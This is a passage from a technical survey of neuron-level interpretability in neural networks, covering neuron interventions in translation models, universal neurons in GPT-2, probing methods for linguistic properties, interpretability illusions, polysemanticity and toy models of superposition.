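Tense was the easiest property to change. In an English-Spanish model, changing a single neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with five neurons, and changing more neurons did not improve them. These figures all use the best-performing values of α, so a user who had to choose α in advance might get lower rates.

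The changes generally lowered BLEU, which fell by 2 points at the best setting for tense. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the reference translation keeps the original tense, so even a perfect translation in the new tense matches it less well.

### What the success rates hide

The counts for tense show what happened when the method failed.

| Change | New tense only | Old tense only | Both | Neither | Total |
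|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

When the goal was to change past to present, 7% of translations kept only the old tense, and in 25% the English verb had no tensed counterpart. When the goal was to change present to past, the figures were 8% and 42%. Translations without a tensed counterpart therefore made up most of the failures, and they account for nearly all of the difference between the two success rates. Among translations with exactly one tense, the method succeeded 91% of the time from past to present and 86% from present to past.

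Bau and colleagues call the loss of tense a partial success. That seems generous if a user wanted the past tense and got an infinitive, or if the decoder dropped the verb. But some verbs would have no tensed counterpart even without the intervention, for example because Spanish uses a noun instead. Counting the same outcomes in translations made without the intervention would show how many of these cases it caused.

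A translation can count as a success and still be bad, because the count depends on only one property of one word. For the phrase "the interested parties", slightly raising a number neuron's activation changed "Las partes interesadas" to the correct singular "La parte interesada", with the article and adjective also changing to agree with the noun. Raising it further produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but makes no sense.

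The researchers suggest that tense was easier to change because the encoder spreads number and gender over more neurons. Spanish grammar may be another reason. A Spanish verb can change tense with a new ending, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder has to find a different noun. When the researchers pushed "parties" towards the masculine, "partes" became "partidos", which usually means political parties. A test limited to nouns with both a masculine and a feminine form, such as those for many professions, would help separate the two explanations. It would also be closer to the problem with doctors and nurses.

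The hidden values of an LSTM always lie between −1 and 1, but the researchers set the tense neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, values that no sentence could produce. These examples therefore show that the decoder's choice of tense is sensitive to this neuron, but not that the neuron normally controls it. The Spanish example is more convincing, because setting the neuron to 0 was enough to change "apoyó" ("supported") to "apoya" ("supports").

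### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the premise to transformers in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five versions of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They recorded the activations of every feed-forward neuron on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four of the same size.

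They also added a baseline that the translation study did not have. Two networks that hold the same information will have some correlated neurons even if neither assigns particular roles to single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models at random, much like the rotation in *Network Dissection*. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other models:

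excess = mean of (highest correlation − highest correlation after mixing)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best matches after mixing average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this figure was above 0.5, although they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Choosing between MaxCorr and MinCorr would have made little difference here. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.05 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one, compared with 0.60 for neuron A in the example. The translation models differed in their training sentences and target languages, so the two measures could differ more.

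Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Most of those that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation:

- The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to words that begin with it.
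- Some neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma.
- Some respond to position in the text, as in the translation encoders.
- Others respond to grammatical features, such as plurals and negation, or to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, so removing just one may do little damage.

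Gurnee and colleagues also found that almost all the universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a recognisable set of words. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The neurons that lower probabilities are concentrated in the last few layers, and they fire far more often when the next word belongs to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when such a word is plausible but not certain, and make the prediction less overconfident.

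One neuron in the last layer seemed to have almost no direct effect on any word, despite its large weights, because the large vector it adds barely favours any word over another. The model then rescales the total to a standard size, which shrinks everything else and makes the probabilities more even. When the researchers forced the neuron to higher values, the predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct word hardly changed. They found the neuron by the size of its weights, and correlations between activations alone would not have revealed its role.

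Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. The networks may still have learned similar things, since Li and colleagues found that vision networks can share a set of directions but spread them differently across their units. Correlating single neurons misses this kind of agreement, which regression and SVCCA are meant to detect.

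### Do universal neurons matter more?

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested the premise by ablation, using the five GPT-2 Small models at three stages of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at the next.

Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. If this is right, about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons account for nearly all of the feed-forward layers' effect on its predictions. Nandan and colleagues do not explain how the model could lose the other 94% or so with so little damage, and the result needs independent replication. In their layer-by-layer tests, removing universal neurons also did far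 more damage in the first layer than in any later one, so the total may be a poor measure of how much universal neurons matter deeper in the network.

Ranking neurons by agreement could also miss some that matter only for unusual text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. The study did not examine neurons, but if the neurons behind the less consistent predictions also differ between models, they would rank low even though their own model relies on them for those words.

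## Ranking neurons by linguistic labels

Agreement between networks can suggest that a neuron is important, but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi and colleagues combined a ranking based on such agreement with a second method, linguistic correlation analysis, which starts from a labelled property, such as part of speech, and looks for the neurons that best predict it.

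They applied both methods to LSTM translation encoders for English, French and German, and to LSTM language models trained on the same source sentences. Each encoder has 2,000 neurons across two layers and reads sentences in both directions. They trained the probes on every neuron's activation for each word in 20,000 sentences and tested them on another 4,000. Automatic taggers supplied most of the labels, so some are probably wrong.

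### A probe with two penalties

The probe is a logistic regression classifier. It has one weight for each combination of neuron and tag. To score a tag for a given word, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(tag) = exp(score of that tag) / sum of exp(score) over all tags

With only two tags, a noun score of 2 and a verb score of 0 give "noun" a probability of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise this loss:

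loss = −Σ log *P*(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct tags a high probability. The second, the L1 penalty from the sentiment study, pushes many weights to zero. The third, the L2 penalty, is greatest for large weights, so it spreads the weight over neurons that carry the same information.

Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 across them. Putting all the weight on one copy makes the L1 and L2 sums both 1. Giving each copy 0.5 leaves the L1 sum at 1 but halves the L2 sum, so the L2 penalty favours using both. An elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

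The values λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The researchers tried nine values of each on English part-of-speech tags and chose 0.00001 for both, which lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. With the strongest penalties, accuracy fell to 14.3%, presumably because the weights were so small that the probe gave every word the same tag.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single tag, the ranking follows the size of the weights, ignoring their sign. Combining the lists for all the tags takes a few more steps:

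1. For each tag, add up the absolute values of all the weights. This total is the tag's weight mass.
2. Choose a small share of the mass. For each tag, take the highest-weighted neurons that together make up this share.
3. Add any of these neurons that are not yet in the overall ranking.
4. Increase the share and repeat until it reaches 100%.

Here is an invented example with four neurons and two tags, each with a weight mass of 10:

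| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | −6 |
| D | 0.5 | 2.5 |

For any share up to 50%, neuron A is enough for nouns and neuron C for verbs, so these two rank first. At 60%, nouns also need neuron B, which ranks third. At 70%, verbs also need neuron D, which ranks fourth. Because each tag has its own weight mass, a neuron that matters only for a rare tag can still rank near the top.

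### Keeping the top or bottom neurons

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the highest- or lowest-ranked neurons and set all the others to zero in the test data, without changing the probe. They also trained new probes on the selected neurons alone. The table gives the accuracy on English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, where a probe using all the neurons reached 93.5%.

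| Neurons kept | Original probe, top | Original probe, bottom | New probe, top | New probe, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

With only the bottom 10% of neurons, the original probe's accuracy is 15.8%, close to the 14.3% it reached under the strongest penalties. The probe had given these neurons very small weights, so the low accuracy doesn't show that they are almost useless.

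The new probe reached 80.6% using only the 200 neurons that the original probe had weighted least. Those neurons must therefore carry a lot of information about part of speech, and the original probe gave them little weight because the same information was available in other neurons. The information is spread across the layer, though unevenly, since the top 200 neurons scored 8.5 points higher.

Averaged over four tagging tasks, new probes trained on the top 10% of neurons beat those trained on the bottom 10% by 25.5 points in the language models, compared with 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information more widely, but acknowledge that the difference may come from the architecture, because the language models read in only one direction. If their layers are otherwise the same size, the language models also have half as many neurons,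 so each 10% group contains only about 100.

### Does the probe recognise tags or words?

An accuracy of 93.5% is only a little better than a simple lookup would achieve, because most words nearly always have the same tag. Dalvi and colleagues calculated a baseline by giving each word its most common tag and giving unknown words the most common tag overall. This baseline reaches 91.6% for English parts of speech.

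| Task | Baseline | Probe, translation model | Probe, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |

Two probes did worse than the baseline. The probe for French part-of-speech tags in the language model fell short by 0.4 points, and the probe for French morphology in the translation model fell short by 1.5 points. The paper's text mentions only the smaller shortfall, but its table shows both.

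The baseline also affects how to interpret the results for selected neurons. On English part-of-speech tags, the new probe trained on the top 20% of neurons reached 91.2%, still below the baseline's 91.6%. The neurons may still contain the relevant information, because the lookup is given the word itself, which must be inferred from the activations in the probe's case. But the probe could reach 91.2% mostly by recognising individual words, even if the neurons didn't represent grammatical categories at all. The evidence is stronger for German tags, where the top 10% of neurons gave 91.4%, about two points above the baseline.

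In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this problem. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues ran this control when they applied linguistic correlation analysis to BERT. With all 9,984 neurons, the probe predicted part of speech with 96.0% accuracy and random labels with about 82%. With 400 selected neurons, the figures were 95.9% and 64%. Using fewer neurons therefore reduces memorisation a lot but does not eliminate it.

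### Focused and distributed properties

To measure how concentrated a property is, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up the first 25% of its weight mass. Months of the year needed only a couple of neurons, and the full stop at the end of a sentence needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and locations were also spread across many neurons.

The researchers describe this as a difference between closed categories, which have fixed members, and open ones, which can gain members. A simpler explanation is that there are only twelve months but thousands of place names. If the probe partly recognises individual words, it will need more neurons for a tag that covers more words, even if the network has no general representation of either tag. The counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L2 penalty spreads the weight over more neurons.

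Some neurons seem to have a clear role. In the English-French model, the ten words that most activated neuron 1925 were nine names of months and "presidential". The top ten for neuron 1960 included "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither". Neuron 1902 was strongly positive for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative for past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated".

The researchers also compared the top neurons for related tags. All adjective forms shared some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also had neurons of their own. One neuron for the general future-tense tag matched several neurons for more specific tags, such as third person singular future. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties. The overlap fits that view, but the probe might also reuse neurons because similar tags apply to many of the same words.

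### Linguistic neurons and translation quality

The tests so far concern the probe. To find out which neurons the translation model itself depends on, Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero while it translated. They started with the ranking by agreement between networks (essentially MaxCorr). Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5%, lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

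They also checked whether statistics from a single model would work as well, ranking neurons by the variance of their activations and by distance from the mean. In the German-English model, removing neurons in either order did less damage than removing them in order of agreement, and the top 50 neurons overlapped by less than 10%. This makes it less likely that agreement simply picks out the neurons whose activations vary most.

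Removing neurons in the order of the linguistic rankings also harmed translation, but less than starting from the top of the ranking by agreement and more than starting from the bottom. Following the ranking for semantic tags, which mark meanings such as locations and events, did slightly more damage than following the one for parts of speech. The researchers do not report the effect of removing neurons in random order, so the experiment does not show whether linguistic neurons matter more to translation than average ones.

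The two kinds of ranking agreed on some neurons, including the ones that track a word's position in the sentence.

### Choosing neurons by performance instead of weight

A large weight does not always mean that a neuron is informative. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that weights depend too much on how neurons correlate, how much they vary and how strong the penalties are. In the two-copy example, the L2 penalty gives each copy half the weight, so both could rank below a less informative neuron that has no copy. A neuron whose activations vary little also needs a larger weight to make the same contribution.

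They proposed choosing neurons by how well they predict the property on new data. The obvious way is to train a probe on each neuron, keep the best one, try adding each of the others, and so on. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would require training about 38,400 probes for a single property.

Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, it fits a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. This consists of a mean for every neuron and a table of how the neurons vary together. To get the probe for neurons 3 and 17 alone, one simply picks out their two means and the matching four entries in the table. The probability of a value *v* given the activations *h* is then:

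*P*(*v* | *h*) = *P*(*h* | *v*) *P*(*v*) / sum of the same product over all values

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied it to 36 languages and found that about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to predict a typical grammatical property reasonably well. For fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, about ten were enough. The probe could largely separate the English past and present tenses with just two BERT neurons. But other sets of 35 might do nearly as well, as the bottom-ranked neurons in the translation model did.

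They also didn't rely on accuracy alone. For Latin, their probe averaged slightly more than 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value did about as well. They therefore preferred mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property, and which was close to zero for Latin.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes activations are Gaussian. Adding a neuron whose activations are not Gaussian can make the probe worse, even though extra information should never do so. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms this problem and introduces probes that generally do better than the 2019 linear probe.

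### Good probes can hide bad rankings

Each of these studies tested its ranking with the same type of probe that produced it, so it is hard to tell a good ranking from a good probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the two by testing each probe with the ranking produced by the other, as well as with random and reversed rankings. Their experiments covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

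In almost half the cases, every ranking did better than random order, and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the other cases, one probe with a random or reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its own supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate on part of speech, partly because it memorised more, while the linear probe was more accurate where the activations did not fit the Gaussian assumption. Comparing each method's accuracy with its own ranking would therefore have made differences between the probes look like differences between the rankings.

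The linear probe also did better with small sets of neurons chosen by the Gaussian ranking than by its own. This supports the suspicion that the probe's weights are a poor guide to the few most informative neurons. For larger sets, the probe's own ranking worked better.

Antverg and Belinkov added a simple ranking called Probeless, which needs no classifier. It scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activations for two values of a property. A neuron that averages 0.6 for singular words and 0.1 for plural ones scores 0.5. If the property has more than two values, it sums the differences over all pairs.

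### Information that the model does not use

To test whether BERT uses the information the probes find, Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected neurons and looked at which word BERT then predicted. Setting neurons to zero was not very informative. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predictions. When they zeroed more, BERT tended to predict punctuation or common words such as "and".

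They had more success when they shifted neurons towards another value of the property:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for new value − mean for old value)

The factor α was largest for the top neuron and fell towards zero down the ranking. A change counted as successful if the model kept the basic word but changed the property, for example from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons succeeded for 37% of words and caused wrong predictions for 49% in total. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero succeeded for none and caused errors for only 1%.

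Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings in tests with probes, but in most cases it was better at changing BERT's predictions. For Spanish number in layer 12, it changed 40% of words with 80 neurons, while the linear ranking changed 23% with 150. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a probe can read overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it.

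However, the comparison favours Probeless, because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. Its top neurons therefore receive the largest shifts. These shifts are also very large. With α set to 8, as it is for the top neuron, a neuron that averages 0.1 for one value and 0.6 for the other would move by 4, probably far beyond its normal range. As with the extreme values for tense in the translation models, a successful intervention does not show that the model normally relies on these neurons.

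### Do the methods pick the same neurons?

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, showed that a retrained probe can reveal little about a ranking. They chose neurons at random from a layer of BERT and trained a classifier to decide whether a word had a given part of speech. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty random neurons gave an accuracy of 81%, and 100 gave 92%. The best ranking they tested reached 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100. Random neurons did well enough that high accuracy alone is poor evidence that a method has found special neurons.

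They proposed judging each ranking by how much it agrees with the others. They compared the top neurons from six methods, including Probeless, the Gaussian probe, IoU, and linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both. Their main score, from 0 to 1, measures how much a method's top neurons overlap with a combined list built from all the methods' votes.

| Method | Agreement score on part of speech |
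|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, both penalties (the 2019 method) | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, L1 penalty | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.365 |
| Linear probe, L2 penalty | 0.362 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 |

The 2019 method scores well here. In one comparison, it shared 66% of its top neurons with Probeless, which works quite differently. This overlap is reassuring because a neuron chosen by two unrelated methods is less likely to be an accident of either. But three of the six methods are versions of the same linear probe, so they can raise each other's scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could dominate the vote this way, and that a method that found a different but valid set of neurons would score badly. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper.

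Agreement also varied between layers. In BERT, the 2019 method's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The researchers think neurons in the last layers are more correlated, which makes it harder to choose between them using a probe.

### The same method on transformers

Durrani and colleagues applied linguistic correlation analysis to four pre-trained models. They joined the activations from all the layers, trained a single probe on them, and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that came within half a point of the full probe's accuracy. BERT needed 400 neurons (4%) for part of speech, 1,000 for finding the boundaries of phrases, and 1,500 for detailed tags that describe a word's role in the sentence.

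They also automated the choice of penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues had set by hand. Their search prefers penalties that make the top 20% of neurons much more accurate than the bottom 20%, with little loss of overall accuracy. This saves work but weakens the masking test as evidence, because the search has already selected for a large gap between the two groups.

Their masking test includes a random control, which the 2019 study lacked. For part of speech in BERT, the probe reached 90.2% with the top 20% of neurons, 28.5% with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%. For the detailed syntactic tags, the figures were 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%, in the same order. The ranking mattered much more for the simpler property than for the more complex one.

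In most models, the top neurons for part of speech were in the lower layers and those for detailed syntactic tags were in the higher layers. BERT's top neurons were spread across all the layers. XLNet, a model of the same size, had more neurons devoted to a single tag.

These studies used the outputs of whole layers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the feed-forward neurons inside the layers of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at zero or active, and they recorded which tokens activated each one, without using linguistic labels.

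In the largest model, 5,351 neurons were token detectors. Each responds to at most five tokens, in almost every context. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Over 80% of these neurons also make the model less likely to predict the word that activated them. The "weather" neuron, for example, lowers the score for "weather" and raises the scores for "patterns" and "conditions".

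In a label-based ranking, a neuron with a large weight for "noun" might respond to only one noun, because a probe could predict part of speech by combining many such token detectors. However, these detectors are concentrated in the first half of the network, so they are a less likely explanation for linguistic neurons in later layers.

Many other neurons in the first half never activated on more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, they made up over 70% of the neurons. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover every position.

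### Grammar in recent language models

Recent studies have moved from tags to sentences and usually test whether the selected neurons affect the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the units in seven language models by how differently they responded to the correct and incorrect sentences. They kept the top 1%, which is 860 in a model with 28 layers of 3,072 units.

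They repeated the selection on two halves of the data, and the overlap between the selected units ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% when they assigned the labels at random among correct sentences. Setting the selected units to zero lowered the models' accuracy at preferring the correct sentence by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

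The average hides large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Losses were also no larger for phenomena where the selection was more consistent. As *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes, removing units can show that they are necessary, but not that they are sufficient or that the researchers have found all the relevant ones.

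In grammatical agreement, one word's form has to match another's, as with a subject and its verb, "these" and "books", or "the girl" and "herself". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that these types of agreement share 15% to 23% of their top units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. The models seem to represent agreement as one category to some extent. Phenomena within other categories that linguists use, such as quantifiers, shared hardly any units.

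Another approach is to rank neurons by their influence on the next word. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, 2025) gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They kept the neurons that contributed unusually often to some of these categories, and found that they could reliably identify the next word's part of speech from which of these neurons contributed. But they calculated the contributions from the model's own prediction, which makes this result less surprising.

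Damage from removing units can also be too general to show that they have a particular grammatical role. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tested features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. Removing them raised the probability the models assigned to ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features did. But it often raised the probability of grammatical sentences about as much, so the features seem to affect sentence probability in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability, which partly avoids this problem because a change that affects both sentences equally cancels out.

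## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers often label a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, and the label can be wrong even when those inputs have an obvious theme. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 for legal contracts and about 3 for recipes. In a dataset with plenty of both, the top 20 texts are all contracts, so the neuron looks like a contract detector. The same neuron looks like a recipe detector if the dataset comes from cookery websites.

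### One BERT neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this happens in practice. They studied the vector that BERT's final layer outputs for a special marker at the start of the text. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole text, and each of its entries is a neuron in the loose sense common in language research.

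Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a common theme in the sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron, then repeated this for the same neuron in other datasets. A neuron often seemed to encode one simple concept within a single dataset, but a different concept in another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes these concepts as entirely unrelated, which means that none of them captures what the neuron encodes.

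Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two sources. Common text collections contain only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and the geometry of the space in which BERT places sentences makes neurons look simpler than they are. One way these could combine is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest on any neuron tend to resemble each other. In another collection, different sentences score highest, but they also resemble each other.

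Here are some invented activations for a single neuron:

| Dataset | Topic of the sentences | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | Football | 2.0 |
| Encyclopaedia | Chemistry | 0.5 |
| Novels | Weddings | 3.0 |
| Novels | Battles | 2.5 |

An investigator who had only the encyclopaedia would label this neuron "football", and one who had only the novels would label it "weddings". Neither would expect battle scenes to activate the neuron more than football does. Pooling the datasets would not help much, because wedding scenes would fill the top of the list. Reading the top sentences from each dataset separately is safer, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

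The same illusion appeared for weighted combinations of neurons. Studying combinations instead of single neurons therefore doesn't solve the problem if researchers still label each combination from its top examples in one dataset.

The study is less informative about feed-forward neurons, which, unlike the entries of BERT's output vector, each pass through an activation function.

### Polysemantic neurons

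A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things within one dataset. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate the neuron contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle visual property the three have in common.

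Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. They distinguish it from a neuron that responds to varied examples of one thing, such as a dog-head detector that fires whichever way the dog is facing. The distinction can be hard to apply, as with the unit for vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found.

Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to trace how a network computes something. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. After thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues still believed that most neurons or directions in vision networks are understandable.

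Language models seem to have more of these neurons. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the 2020 study of feed-forward layers as key-value memories found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues also warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning in their top examples and show the others only at lower activations, like the contract neuron that also responds to recipes.

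InceptionV1 also offers a clue to how such neurons arise. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

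### Storing three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks trained on artificial data. The inputs are lists of features, meaning properties that the network may represent, whether or not people have a name for them. The network has to squeeze the list *x* into a smaller number of neurons *h* and then reconstruct it as *x*′. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the equations as:

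*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is the table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared differences between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Suppose there are three equally important features, "cat", "car" and "tree", and only two neurons. The network can give the features directions spaced evenly around a circle: (0.5, 0.87) for cat, (0.5, −0.87) for car and (−1, 0) for tree. To reconstruct a feature, it multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU, with all constants set to zero.

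| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sums for cat, car, tree | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reconstruction is perfect. The other two features get sums of −0.5, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, and the ReLU removes them. But neuron 1 has the same activation for a cat as for a car, so sorting single-feature inputs by its activation would put cats and cars mixed together at the top. Rotating the three directions doesn't help, because at most one of them can be at a right angle to a given neuron's axis, so each neuron always responds to at least two features.

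The arrangement works badly when features occur together. If a cat and a car are both present, the network reconstructs each at half strength. When all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the network reconstructs nothing.

The alternative is to give cat and car a neuron each and ignore trees. Which option is better depends on how often the features occur. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, the average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ with three directions, and *p*(1 − *p*) with a neuron each for cat and car and the best constant guess for tree.

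| How often each feature is present | Error with three directions | Error with a neuron each for two features |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.250 |

When features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present, adding the third one does almost no harm. Many properties of text and images are probably sparse, since most sentences are not in Korean and most pictures contain no cats.

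Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two neurons on five features, at different levels of sparsity, and found that networks represent more features than they have neurons only when the features are sparse enough. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that, for some network sizes, the directions form a regular polygon, like the triangle in this example. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also describes an intermediate case, in which the directions overlap but the network still fails to represent some features.

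The two neurons in this toy network have no activation function, unlike the feed-forward neurons in a real model. A function such as ReLU can encourage features to line up with individual neurons, as the rotation test on image classifiers suggested. The toy network shows that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but we can't infer from it how common they are in language models.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

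Superposition is only one possible explanation. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In the simplest, a network has enough neurons for its features, but individual features don't correspond to individual neurons. The distributed code for trees and cars, in which both neurons responded to both objects, is an example.

Bricken and colleagues found another way neurons can become polysemantic when they tried to prevent superposition by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common properties, A, B, C and D, and each property determines the next word. The layer has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

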